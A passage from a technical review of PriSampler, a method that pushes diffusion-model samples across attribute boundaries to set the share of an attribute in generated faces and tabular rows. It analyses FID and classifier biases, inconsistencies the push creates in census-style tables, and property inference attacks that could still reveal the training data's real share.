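where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature this reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. FID therefore rises if the generated images differ from the reference on average, and also if they vary too little or too much.

Hu and Pang calculated each model's FID against its own training photographs. The table gives the FID without and with the push for models whose training photographs were 30% men and 50% men.

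| Sampler | Model | 30% men, no push | 30% men, push | 50% men, no push | 50% men, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | DDPM | 25.55 | 40.00 | 28.96 | 49.58 |
| Stochastic | VPSDE | 20.22 | 38.89 | 21.65 | 42.82 |
| Stochastic | SMLD | 24.72 | 45.52 | 25.48 | 46.95 |
| Stochastic | VESDE | 35.94 | 57.47 | 39.31 | 49.75 |
| Deterministic | DDPM | 23.34 | 44.41 | 24.47 | 47.68 |
| Deterministic | VPSDE | 8.68 | 50.66 | 8.96 | 45.33 |

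Some increase in FID is unavoidable when the target share differs from the reference. If the average features of men and women differ by a vector δ, raising the share of men from 30% to 50% moves the overall mean by 0.2δ, which adds 0.04‖δ‖² to FID's first term even if every image is perfect. *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models* (2021) used a face dataset in which people without glasses outnumber those with glasses at least five to one. Generating both equally often would have made FID a misleading measure of image quality, so the paper sampled attributes in the dataset's proportions when computing it.

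The models trained on 50% men needed no correction, yet their FID rose by 22 on average, almost the same as the 23 for the models trained on 30% men. With the deterministic sampler, VPSDE's FID rose from 8.96 to 45.33 while its share moved from 49.37% to 51.68%, further from the target. Nearly all of the rise in FID therefore comes from the push itself, not from the change in proportions. At a real share of 10% the average rise was larger, at 29, but that group included VPSDE's longest push (220), so the extra rise need not come from the change in proportions.

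Hu and Pang did not try moving only the surplus. Doing so might avoid much of this drawback, because a balanced model would then need no pushes.

They attribute the higher FID to lost variety, since the push confines the samples to part of the space, and judge that the images still look realistic. The choice of reference images may also contribute. A model trained on only 1,000 photographs can partly memorise them, and near copies of the reference images get a very low FID. A push that turns a near copy into a new face would raise the FID even if the new face were just as good. This could explain some of VPSDE's rise from below 9 to above 45. It is a weaker explanation for SMLD, which was trained on 50,000 photographs and whose FID still rose by about 21 points.

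An owner can isolate the damage that pushing causes in any model by pushing samples in the proportions the model already produces, for example 28% toward "male" and 72% away from it. The share then stays roughly the same, so any rise in FID comes from the push. For the final batch, the owner can choose reference photographs that match the target share.

### When two FIDs are comparable

The FIDs in the table should not be compared between the two samplers. The usual FID calculation puts the means and covariances of a finite batch straight into the formula, which biases the result by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n for n images. A batch of 500 images is too small to determine the covariance of 2,048 features, so some of the gap between VPSDE's 20.22 with the stochastic sampler and 8.68 with the deterministic one may come from the number of images.

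Using equal numbers of samples helps, but the comparison can still be biased because the size of the bias depends on the model. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) plotted FID against 1/n, where n is the number of samples, for several GANs and found straight lines with different slopes. Two separately trained networks with the same design swapped ranks as n grew. Pushed and unpushed samples could also have different slopes.

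The owner can reduce this bias by extrapolating the FID to infinitely many images. In a simple version, the owner splits the batch into one third and two thirds, computes the FID of each part, and subtracts the smaller part's FID from twice the larger part's. If 5,000 images give an FID of 32 and another 10,000 give 31, the estimate is 2 × 31 − 32 = 30. This cancels the part of the bias proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of images.

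FID also changes noticeably with the software, according to *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022). It depends on the Inception-v3 weights, which differ between PyTorch and TensorFlow, and on how the images are resized to the 299 × 299 pixels the network expects. A 64 × 64 face has to be enlarged a lot, so the owner should run the generated and reference images through the same code. An increase of 20 points also doesn't mean the same thing on every dataset. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that how strongly FID responds to sample quality depends on how densely the reference images cluster and in how many directions they vary.

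### Correcting the count for classifier errors

More images reduce chance error but not the errors of the classifier that does the counting. Suppose it recognises a fraction a₊ of the samples that have the attribute and a fraction a₋ of those that lack it. If the true share is p, then

measured share = p·a₊ + (1 − p)(1 − a₋)

and solving for p gives

p = (measured share + a₋ − 1) / (a₊ + a₋ − 1)

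This has the same form as the earlier formula for q, because a misclassified sample changes the count the same way a failed push does.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested the correction on hand-labelled generated images. Women made up 64.2% of about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2. A classifier that correctly classified 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men measured the share as 61.0%. The correction gives (0.610 + 0.983 − 1)/(0.947 + 0.983 − 1) = 63.8%, which removes most of the error. A classifier with high accuracy can still measure the share wrongly. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, a classifier with an average accuracy of 98.7% measured a share of 20.3%, while the hand labels gave 18.6%. The correction reduced the estimate to 18.7%.

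Errors of this size matter for the gender experiment because the StyleGAN2 classifier would measure a batch with exactly 50% men as 51.8% male, an error larger than the average miss with either sampler. Hu and Pang do not report how accurate their classifier was on men and women separately, so the measured shares can't be corrected. Teo and colleagues raise the same doubt about earlier work on fair generators, because some of the reported improvements were smaller than the measurement errors they found.

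The correction is accurate only if the estimates of a₊ and a₋ are. Teo and colleagues measured them on real photographs, which worked well for ordinary generated images, but pushed images may contain distortions that change the classifier's error rates. The owner should therefore measure a₊ and a₋ on pushed images that people have labelled. Labelling 400 images of men and 400 of women would leave an uncertainty of about 0.7 percentage points in the corrected share, if the classifier is about as accurate as the one above.

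### Why a second classifier helps

*PriSampler* uses the same classifier to label the SVM's training samples and to count men, so the count doesn't reveal that classifier's mistakes. A second classifier, preferably with a different design and different training labels, gives a more independent count.

Classifiers agree more on some attributes than on others. For CASL, the method compared with BoundaryDiffusion in the section on pushing, He and colleagues trained four networks on CelebA and reported each network's accuracy on 40 attributes. Their figures imply that in a batch that is half men, the networks would measure the share of men as 49.3% to 49.9%. In a batch that is half young people, they would measure the share of young people as 62% to 66%, because they label 30% to 40% of the older people as young.

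Such a bias can go unnoticed until the owner changes the share. Of the four networks, the one that recognises age best would measure a true share of 79.4% young as 81.6%, which looks accurate, but it would measure a true share of 50% as 62.4%. If the classifier in *PriSampler* made similar errors, the DDPM's 57.4% in the test on gender and age would correspond to a true share of about 42%, below the target instead of above it.

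A second network trained on the same labels learns their mistakes. For instance, CelebA's "young" label depends on the person's gender, so four networks trained on it will agree even where the label is wrong. People should therefore label at least a small random sample of the batch.

### Quality and variety within each group

A single FID for the whole batch can hide damage to one group. If most of the images of men started as images of women, the push has probably damaged them more than the final images of women, whose better quality will offset the damage in the combined score. The owner should compute a separate FID for each group, comparing the generated men with photographs of men and the generated women with photographs of women.

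*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check on generated medical images. Its generator had the best FID overall on photographs of the eye, but a competing generator did slightly better for Black patients. Because the bias in FID grows as groups get smaller, the paper repeats many comparisons with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a similar measure whose estimate is unbiased. The same generator scored best on both measures in 38 of 42 demographic groups.

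Neither measure distinguishes distorted images from a loss of variety. To do that, Ibrahim and colleagues use precision and coverage. They define a neighbourhood around each real image in feature space, extending to its tenth-nearest real image. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one neighbourhood. Coverage is the fraction of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated image. A push that distorts faces should lower precision. If coverage falls but precision does not, the faces are still convincing but too alike. *PriSampler* reports neither precision nor coverage, so its explanation that the push reduces variety remains untested.

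Recall, a related measure, is less suitable here because it draws the neighbourhoods around the generated images and counts the real images inside them. The neighbourhoods of a few widely scattered failures can cover a large area and raise the score. On chest X-rays, the generator with the highest recall (0.48, against 0.39 for CompDiff) had the lowest coverage (0.08, against 0.14). A long push may produce such outliers, so an owner who relied on recall could mistake them for variety.

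### What editing tests add

BoundaryDiffusion is a second source of evidence on how boundary pushes affect images. Zhu and colleagues added or removed smiles in photographs from CelebA-HQ and compared the results with those of two methods that need training: Kwon and colleagues' h-space method, and DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each edit.

| Method | Match with requested change | Layout preserved | Identity preserved | FID |
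|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionCLIP | 0.17 | 93.7% | 0.70 | 86.2 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 0.19 | 87.9% | not reported | 68.4 |
| BoundaryDiffusion | 0.17 | 90.4% | 0.73 | 63.1 |

The first column uses CLIP to measure whether the image changed in the same direction as its description. Both competing methods were trained directly on this score, so coming close to them is a good result for BoundaryDiffusion. The second column compares the outlines of facial regions before and after the edit, and the third compares the faces using a face-recognition network. These results show that a boundary push can compete with trained editing methods on smiles. However, all four scores are averages, so they don't show how many faces ended up smiling.

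He and colleagues tested BoundaryDiffusion on more attributes and found it less precise. Their main score is the ratio of intended to unrelated change from the section on pushing. They used 32 photographs per attribute and repeated the scoring with each of their four classifiers. BoundaryDiffusion's scores were as follows:

| Attribute | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
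| Smiling | 1.23 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Big nose | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| Young | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| Beard | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| Blond hair | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

For blond hair, the push changed unrelated attributes, on average, about as much as it changed the hair. Kwon et al.'s method scored higher than BoundaryDiffusion on all five attributes with the ResNet-18 classifier. CASL's lead depends on the classifier. It scored highest on every attribute with the ResNet-18, but SwiftEdit, a text-guided editor, scored higher on smiling with each of the other three classifiers. He et al. advise against comparing scores from different classifiers.

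The comparison may also be unfair to BoundaryDiffusion. He and colleagues moved samples over a range of −500 to 500, while the examples in Zhu and colleagues' test of editing strength stop at 150, and it is mainly long moves that change other attributes. Some of the change in unrelated attributes also comes from converting a photograph into noise and back. With no edit, this step alone scored 0.68 on smiling, so it had already shifted the classifiers' scores.

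An owner who generates new faces skips that conversion and can measure side effects more cleanly. The owner can use the deterministic sampler to finish each intermediate sample twice, once with the push and once without, so that the two faces differ only because of the push. Scoring both faces for the other attributes then shows which ones the push changed.

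## Applying the method to tabular generators

A table of bank customers or patients mixes numbers, such as age, with categories, such as marital status. Gaussian noise suits the numbers but not the categories, because adding 0.3 to "married" is meaningless. Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) solved this in *TabDDPM* by using one kind of diffusion for the numbers and another for the categories. Hu and Pang used TabDDPM for all their tests on tables, and newer work such as *Usefulness of Quantile-Aware Diffusion Modeling for Highly Imbalanced Tabular Data* (2026) builds on it.

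### How TabDDPM generates a row

TabDDPM first replaces each number with the standard normal value of the same rank, so the median age becomes 0 and an age higher than 84% of the others becomes 1. It then adds and removes Gaussian noise as a DDPM does with pixels.

A categorical column with K possible values becomes a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the actual value and 0 for the others. Male is (1, 0) and female is (0, 1). Multinomial diffusion adds noise by replacing the value with a random one. At step t, the probabilities of the noisy values are

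ᾱ_t · x_0 + (1 − ᾱ_t)/K

At ᾱ_t = 0.5, a man's row still has "male" in the sex column with 75% probability. A relationship column with six values keeps its original value with 58% probability and takes each of the other five with 8% probability.

Generation starts from Gaussian noise in the numeric columns and random values in the categorical ones. At each step, a single network reads the whole noisy row. It predicts the noise in the numeric columns and, for each categorical column, the probabilities x̂_0 of the clean values. The sampler then draws the next value of each categorical column with probabilities proportional to

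[(1 − β_t) · x_t + β_t/K] ⊙ [ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0 + (1 − ᾱ_{t−1})/K]

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The first bracket favours the current value and the second favours the value the network expects.

Diffusion adds noise to each column independently, so links between columns, such as husbands being men, can only come from the network's predictions during denoising. For classification datasets, the network also receives the class label, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000, so the label is fixed before generation starts.

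### Results on three datasets

For tables, *PriSampler* reads each label from the row itself, as mentioned earlier, and pushes at t = 0, when the row is finished.

Hu and Pang tested the method on Adult (48,842 records from the 1994 US census), Churn (10,000 bank customers) and Cardio (70,000 patients), generating 50,000 rows each time. To measure how useful the generated rows were, they trained CatBoost, a classifier based on decision trees, on them and tested it on real rows. The classifier's F1 score combines its precision and recall, and higher is better.

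| Dataset | Attribute | Real share | Share, no push | Share, push | F1, no push | F1, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Male | 67.05% | 67.43% | 50.00% | 79.58 | 79.18 |
| Adult | Under 30 | 29.81% | 29.46% | 50.00% | 79.58 | 79.16 |
| Adult | Race, five values | 0.83% to 85.34% | 0.45% to 88.15% | 20.00% each | 79.58 | 78.59 |
| Churn | Male | 54.47% | 56.16% | 50.00% | 75.75 | 74.19 |
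| Churn | Credit score under 600 | 30.19% | 29.42% | 50.00% | 75.75 | 75.12 |
| Churn | Under 30 | 16.75% | 16.64% | 50.00% | 75.75 | 69.33 |
| Cardio | Male | 34.87% | 34.50% | 50.00% | 73.54 | 73.67 |
| Cardio | 50 or older | 69.34% | 69.18% | 50.00% | 73.54 | 72.78 |
| Cardio | Smoker | 8.84% | 7.84% | 50.00% | 73.54 | 73.44 |

They also controlled gender and country together on Churn. Without a push, 56.16% of the customers were men, and 51.30% lived in France, 25.71% in Germany and 22.99% in Spain. With the push, half were men and the countries' shares were 33.34%, 33.33% and 33.33%. F1 fell from 75.75 to 72.96.

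The drops in F1 are small except for age on Churn, where F1 fell by 6.4 points. In Kotelnikov and colleagues' tests on Churn, which used a similar procedure, TabDDPM scored 75.5 and the weakest of the four other generators scored 68.8. Pushing age therefore lowered F1 about as much as switching from TabDDPM to the weakest generator would.

The shares are much more exact than on images. With independent draws, the count would vary by about 112 rows in 50,000, but every binary attribute came out at 50.00%. The owner must have pushed fixed numbers of rows in each direction, and practically every push must have succeeded. The country figures are also consistent with fixed numbers. Dividing 25,000 men and 25,000 women as evenly as possible among three countries, with each leftover row going to the first, gives 16,668, 16,666 and 16,666 rows, which match the reported percentages after rounding.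 If the rows were divided this way, the six combinations of gender and country were balanced as well.

When both success rates are 100%, the formula for the share reduces to q = γ. The owner of a tabular generator can therefore reach any target share, including 0% and 100%, without calibration.

### Why the shares are so exact

Hu and Pang attribute the result to attributes in tables being disentangled, because each has its own column. But separate columns can still depend on each other. A simpler explanation is that a push at t = 0 overwrites the column. Hu and Pang do not test this and link to no code of their own, so this explanation is inferred from their published settings and results.

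If the push acts on the one-hot vectors, a man and a woman are closest when their rows agree in every column except sex, which puts them √2 ≈ 1.41 units apart. The SVM's maximum-margin boundary therefore lies halfway between such a pair, at right angles to the line joining them. Its normal vector is (0.71, −0.71) in the two sex coordinates and zero elsewhere. "Husband" gets no weight, even though it predicts sex almost perfectly, because the sex column already separates the groups completely.

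Hu and Pang used a push strength of 50 for gender. On a man's row, a push of −50 changes the sex coordinates from (1, 0) to about (−34, 35), which is read as "female" because the second coordinate is larger. A push of −0.8 would have done the same, and in any one-hot column a push of one unit can change any value to any other. The published strengths for categories range from 5 to 100, so every push succeeds, just as writing "female" directly in the column would.

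The results for marital status on Adult support this explanation. The rarest of the attribute's seven values, married to a member of the armed forces, appeared in about 0.01% of the rows TabDDPM generated, or five in 50,000. A boundary fitted to so few examples could hardly capture what such people have in common, yet the push raised their share to the target of one seventh.

Hu and Pang used a push strength of 1 for numeric columns, but the unit is unclear. After TabDDPM's transformation, the "under 30" boundary on Adult lies at about −0.54. Moving half the rows one unit toward younger ages and half one unit toward older ages would leave only about 37% under 30, so the pushes must have been longer to reach 50.00%. Hu and Pang may have pushed along w instead of the unit vector n. The SVM makes w long when the two groups nearly touch, as 29-year-olds and 30-year-olds do. With 10,000 training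 rows, w would be about 15 units long, enough to move every row to the intended side of the boundary.

According to the section on pushing, the strengths for images more likely referred to a unit vector. The tables suggest they did not, so the image pushes may have been much shorter than they appear.

Pushing rows 15 units along the age column could also erase their real ages. The software that converts normal values back to ages turns anything beyond the range it saw in training into the lowest or highest age. In Adult these are 17 and 90, so the pushed rows could contain almost no other ages. *PriSampler* does not report the distribution of ages after the push. Losing the real ages would lower F1 much more if age was one of the best predictors than if other columns carried the same information. This may be why F1 fell by only 0.4 points on Adult and by 6.4 on Churn.

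The owner can avoid the pile-up by drawing each pushed row's new age at random from the generated ages on the intended side of 30. The age column then looks realistic on its own, but the new ages are still unrelated to the other columns.

### A husband who is female

A generated Adult row might describe a 45-year-old married man with the relationship "Husband" and an income above $50,000. If the push changes only his sex, the row describes a woman whose relationship is still "Husband". In an image, the remaining denoising steps could adjust the rest of the face, but after a push at t = 0 no steps remain to adjust the other columns.

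*Rule-adhering synthetic data* (2022) uses "husbands are male and wives are female" as one of its rules for Adult and notes that real exceptions are very rare. To estimate how many contradictions a push creates, we can start with 100 generated rows in roughly the same proportions as Adult, with 67 men (40 of them husbands) and 33 women (5 of them wives). The last column shows the result of raising the share of women while keeping the mix of relationships within each sex the same.

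| Rows per 100 | No push | Push half each way | Push 17 random men | Same mix within each sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male husbands | 40 | 20 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Female husbands | 0 | 20 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Female wives | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.6 |
| Male wives | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Other men | 27 | 27.5 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Other women | 28 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 42.4 |

Pushing every row, as *PriSampler* does, would put a contradiction in more than a fifth of them. Pushing only the surplus would more than halve that number. *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data* (2026) counted the same errors in Adult rows from an image generator adapted to tables, without any push. With related columns placed close together, 7.6% of the rows described female husbands and 3.84% described male wives.

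The owner could avoid these contradictions by choosing all 17 men from the 27 who are not husbands. The owner could not use the boundary to choose them, because at t = 0 all men are equally far from it, and would need a separate rule or a classifier that predicts sex from the other columns. But husbands would then make up 80% of the remaining men instead of 60%, so the data would misrepresent men in a different way. Discarding surplus men at random would give the figures in the last column of the table, but would waste rows.

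Most of the damage distorts relationships between columns without producing impossible combinations of values. In the Adult dataset, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. A push that ignores the other columns leaves both figures at 24%. This may suit someone who wants data without a pay gap, but it removes the gap for anyone who wants to study it.

The problem is worst for rare groups. Without a push, 0.62% of the Adult rows were American Indian or Eskimo, or about 310 in 50,000. With a target of 20%, there were 10,000, so at least 9,690 of them had started as rows for people of other races. An analyst who used these rows to study American Indians would mostly be studying white Americans whose race entry had been changed. Contradictory rows may also help an outsider infer the real share, as the next section discusses.

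### Why F1 can miss the damage

F1 measures how well a classifier trained on the generated rows predicts one column in real rows. For Adult, that column is income. Relationship, education and occupation still predict income after a push on sex, so the classifier can ignore the sex column with little loss in F1. The test also doesn't expose contradictions such as female husbands, because the real rows contain practically none. On Cardio, F1 even rose by 0.13 points when the push changed gender.

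*Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar case, in which a classifier's score failed to reveal large errors in generated data. On a dataset of credit card clients, a generator based on a language model had an error of 70% on the associations between pairs of columns. A classifier trained on the generated rows still had an area under the ROC curve of 0.755 when tested on real rows (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), close to the 0.770 of a classifier trained on real rows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some columns matter little for the prediction, so errors in them barely affect the score.

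### Checks that find the damage

**Pairwise associations.** For two categorical columns, Zhang and colleagues compare how often each combination of values occurs in the real and the generated table. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two frequencies. On Adult, TabDDPM without a push had an average error of 3.01% over all pairs of columns.

Changing the share changes these frequencies even when nothing has gone wrong, so the owner should first reweight the real rows to give men and women their target shares. In the example above, comparing the second column of figures with the last gives an error of 30% for sex and relationship. A push on sex affects only the pairs that include sex, so the owner should report those pairs separately. An average over all pairs would understate the error.

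**Impossible combinations.** *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) lists the valid combinations of values, such as a city with its state and country, and looks up every generated row in the list. Which rules matter depends on the attribute:

- For sex in medical tables, *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) lists ten diagnosis codes that only women can have, such as ovarian cancer, and five that only men can have.
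- For age, SDNIST, a tool for evaluating synthetic data, includes the rule that a child under 15 cannot be a disabled veteran. It is one of 30 impossible combinations the tool detects, according to *A Comparison of SynDiffix Multi-table versus Single-table Synthetic Data* (2024).

The owner also needs to count violations before the push, because generators produce some without it. Adult records education twice, as a diploma and as a number, so only 16 pairs are valid. *Why LLMs Are Bad at Synthetic Table Generation* (2024) found invalid pairs in 83.9% of the rows from one GAN, but in 1.4% of those from TabSyn, the diffusion model that Zhang and colleagues introduced. Zhao, Raheem and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthesis Without Training* that all three trained generators they tested broke this rule, and that none of their scores for realism or usefulness detected these violations. *Beyond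 Distribution Matching* (2026) shows similar errors in rows from TabDiff, a newer diffusion model, including incompatible values for marital status and relationship.

The owner can compute the income classifier's F1 score separately for real men and real women. It also helps to train a second classifier on the generated rows to predict sex from the other columns, then test it on real rows. If the push assigned sex without regard to the rest of the row, this classifier will do no better than chance. Training the same classifier on rows generated without the push gives a baseline for comparison.

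This failure can improve some fairness scores. One is the error rate of a classifier that predicts sex from the other generated columns, where 50% counts as perfectly fair. Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* that assigning the attribute at random produces a good score without removing any bias from the data. They therefore also infer each row's sex from its other columns, which would count a female husband as a man, and check whether the rows still cluster by inferred sex.

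### Would a push midway be better?

A push before denoising ends would let the network adjust the other columns in the remaining steps. For age and other numeric columns in TabDDPM, the push would work much as it does for images. The owner would move the noisy age at step t, and the network could then change marital status or education to fit.

The method is harder to apply to categories because every intermediate sample in TabDDPM contains whole categories, and a push turns them into fractions that the network was not trained on. The owner would have to round these back to categories, and rounding either changes a value completely or leaves it unchanged.

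Changing only the sex would often fail. The 100 unpushed rows from the earlier example show why, assuming an ideal network whose only input columns are sex and relationship. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, the owner changes a row's sex to "female" while its relationship still reads "Husband". A noisy "female" is three times as likely to come from a woman as from a man, but a noisy "Husband" is seven times as likely to come from a husband as from anyone else. Husbands are also common, so 76% of such rows would finish male and 24% female. None would be female husbands, but only because the network usually undoes the push.

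A boundary fitted midway would do somewhat better than this. The noisy sex column no longer determines the final sex, so the SVM would also give weight to "Husband", and the push would change both columns. In images, this kind of overlap is usually unwanted. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that 97% of the blond people in CelebA are women, so a direction for "blond" can also change gender. In a table, the overlap is useful because the owner wants "Husband" to change when the person's sex changes to female.

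TabSyn avoids the rounding by working in a continuous space. It first trains an autoencoder that turns each row into a list of continuous numbers, using a transformer to model the relations between columns. It then runs Gaussian diffusion on those numbers and decodes the result into a row. The owner could fit a boundary to the noisy numbers and push samples in that space, as with a latent diffusion model for images. Zhang and colleagues measured a pairwise error of 1.54% for TabSyn on Adult, about half of TabDDPM's. Skipping the autoencoder would be a poor shortcut, because applying Gaussian diffusion directly to one-hot vectors raised the error to 6.92%.

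The push strengths and steps from the image experiments would not carry over to TabSyn. Like SMLD, TabSyn adds noise without shrinking the data, and it uses fewer than 20 steps, so there are few points at which to push. A push at t = 0 would also no longer be guaranteed to succeed, and the owner would have to measure s₊ and s₋ again.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested a midway linear push in TabDDPM or TabSyn. *From Search To Sampling* (2025) steers TabSyn during generation, but it uses a reward function and aims to find changes that would get a person a better decision from an algorithm.

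The closest test of setting a share during sampling is *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, by Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026). They train a diffusion model that takes a protected attribute, such as sex, as an input, then choose each value with a probability of 50% when generating, so the model can build the whole row around the chosen value. Its average pairwise error over the Adult, Bank and COMPAS datasets was 3.4%, which they report as the lowest of any published method. But classifiers trained on its rows scored about 15 points lower than those trained on rows from the strongest alternatives, so low pairwise error does not guarantee useful rows. The method also needs the attribute as an input during training, whereas an owner can add a boundary push to a model that is already trained.

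## Whether the real share stays hidden

If a company sets the share at 50% to hide that the real share in its training data is 30%, outsiders should not be able to infer the 30% from the output. *PriSampler* shows that its pushes change the share an outsider would count, but an outsider may be able to analyze the output in other ways.

In *PriSampler*'s threat model, the outsider has only the generated samples and doesn't know which diffusion model or sampler produced them. For a table, the outsider counts the rows with the attribute and divides by the total. For images, the outsider needs a classifier to recognise the attribute, either an existing one or one trained on other labelled photographs. The resulting fraction is the outsider's estimate of the real share.

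Hu and Pang give examples of the harm this could do. A competitor could use a rival's customer statistics to target its own advertising, and evidence of an imbalance by gender or race could lead to accusations of discrimination. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, because a share describes a dataset and not a person. It allows a possible exception for federated learning, where several parties train a model together and one party's data may cover only a few people. The objection is sound for individuals, but a business can have good reasons to keep a statistic confidential even if it identifies nobody.

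*Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same count can also serve as a fairness audit. An auditor who counts pushed samples would correctly find the output balanced, but would learn nothing about the imbalance in the training data.

### How accurate counting is without a defence

Counting is very accurate on tabular data. Hu and Pang tested twelve attributes across the Adult, Churn and Cardio datasets, and their estimates were off from the real share by 0.11 to 1.69 percentage points. For gender on their 20 CelebA models, the errors ranged from 0 to 6.8 points.

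Hu and Pang also tried public face generators, called EDM models, which other researchers had trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr. The errors for gender, age, smiling and eyeglasses were all below 4 points. These photographs have no attribute labels, so Hu and Pang used their classifier's count on the training photographs as the real share. The classifier's mistakes therefore largely cancel in this comparison, but an outsider's estimate would include them.

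The estimates became stable after about 500 samples. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models*, give a bound that helps explain why so few are enough. If the classifier adds an error of at most ε_d, the probability of missing the model's share by ε + ε_d or more, with m samples, is at most

2e^(−2mε²)

For 200 samples and ε = 0.1, this is 3.7%. In the experiments with 200 samples, the errors were typically below 10 points. With CLIP as the classifier, the attack needed no labelled photographs and worked about as well on faces.

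More samples don't correct a classifier's bias. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels 80% of the people aged 18 to 20 and 90% of those in their thirties. If the true share of the younger group is 90%, the measured share is 73%. An outsider who knows the two accuracies can recover the true share with the correction from the section on image generators.

Better generators reveal more about the real share. When Hu and Pang attacked ten snapshots of one VPSDE model taken during training, their estimates of the share generally became more accurate as the FID improved. Luo and colleagues compared different kinds of generator trained on faces that were half male. Their estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.6 points on three diffusion models. On older kinds of generator, they were off by 9.1 and 11.4 points for two GANs and 20.1 points for a variational autoencoder.

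Some of the remaining errors are systematic. With the deterministic sampler used in the defence experiments, Hu and Pang's DDPMs produced too few men at every real share, for example 36.6% instead of 40%. An outsider could train similar models on datasets with known shares, measure how far their output falls short, and correct the estimate. Researchers call these shadow models and used them to attack classifiers long before anyone attacked diffusion models.

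### Other ways to infer properties

A classifier produces no samples to count, so early attacks inferred the share from its parameters. According to *SoK* (2025), Ateniese and colleagues made the first such attacks, on hidden Markov models and support vector machines, and Ganju and colleagues extended them to neural networks. The attacker trains many shadow models on datasets with different shares, then trains a meta-classifier to recognise the share from a model's parameters. Later attacks needed only the model's outputs. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced one that beat the best known parameter-based attack in most settings, so withholding a model's parameters does not by itself protect the share.

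Zhou and colleagues made the first property inference attacks on GANs, mostly by counting how many generated samples had the attribute. The average error was 2.4 points for gender in CelebA, 9.7 for age in a dataset of Asian faces, and 2.9 for income in census data. They also tried attacks that used input vectors optimised on shadow GANs. This helped when the attacker could generate only about 100 to 125 samples, but random inputs worked better with many samples.

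The attack also works on properties other than shares. For diffusion models that generate graphs, such as molecules, *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) estimates the average number of links per node in the training graphs by computing that average on generated graphs. The estimate was within 14% of the true value for all 18 combinations of model and dataset.

Counting works less well for rare attributes, where the outsider may only want to know whether any training samples had the attribute. *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that compares features instead. To find out whether a generator's training set included a certain model of car, the attacker collects a few photographs of that car and converts them, along with 10,000 generated images, into lists of features. Unusually strong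 similarity between the photographs and some of the generated images suggests that the car was in the training set. Shadow models help the attacker choose the similarity threshold.

They report the area under the ROC curve:

| Target | Feature similarity | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Object classes in ImageNet | 0.81 to 0.98 | 0.67 to 0.82 |
| Car models | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.66 to 0.87 |
| Identities of celebrities | 0.62 to 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

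No car model made up more than 0.1% of the training photographs. An owner who used boundary pushes to remove a rare attribute from the output might therefore still reveal that the training data contained it, because related features could remain in other images. Wang and colleagues did not test this defence.

### What the pushes would have to achieve

Hu and Pang argue that even an outsider who knows about the defence cannot infer the real share accurately, because the pushes obscure the attribute, but they did not test this. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) relies on *PriSampler* for both the attack and the countermeasure. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested a boundary push against an outsider who knows about the defence.

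We can at least describe what perfect secrecy would look like. Let f₁ be the distribution of samples with the attribute and f₀ the distribution of those without it. If the model reproduces the real share p, its output follows

p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₀

The output of an ideal defence would follow

γ·f₁ + (1 − γ)·f₀

The second formula does not contain p. If f₁ and f₀ do not depend on p either, and the owner chose γ without regard to p, no analysis of the output could reveal the real share, even if the outsider knew exactly how the defence worked. Discarding surplus samples at random would produce this mixture. A boundary push produces it only if the images it changes from women to men are statistically indistinguishable from the images of men the model would have generated anyway.

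An outsider who knows that the target share γ is 50% learns that the count is uninformative and has to rely on other evidence. This still hides the real share, but it does not mislead the outsider. The choice of γ can also reveal the real share. If the owner always sets γ 20 points above the real share, anyone who knows this rule can subtract 20 points from γ to find it.

Exact shares, such as the 50.00% in the tabular results, make the defence easy to spot. An owner who wants to hide it could choose each sample's direction at random and accept more variation in the share.

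### Other attributes can reveal the share

In an earlier example, 12% of a model's men and 3% of its women wore eyeglasses, or 5.7% of all faces at a share of 30% men. Suppose the owner makes the "male" direction perpendicular to "eyeglasses", and the push changes gender without changing eyeglasses at all. The output is then half male, but the share with eyeglasses is still 5.7% instead of 7.5%. An outsider who knows the two rates from similar photographs can calculate

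(5.7 − 3)/(12 − 3) = 30%

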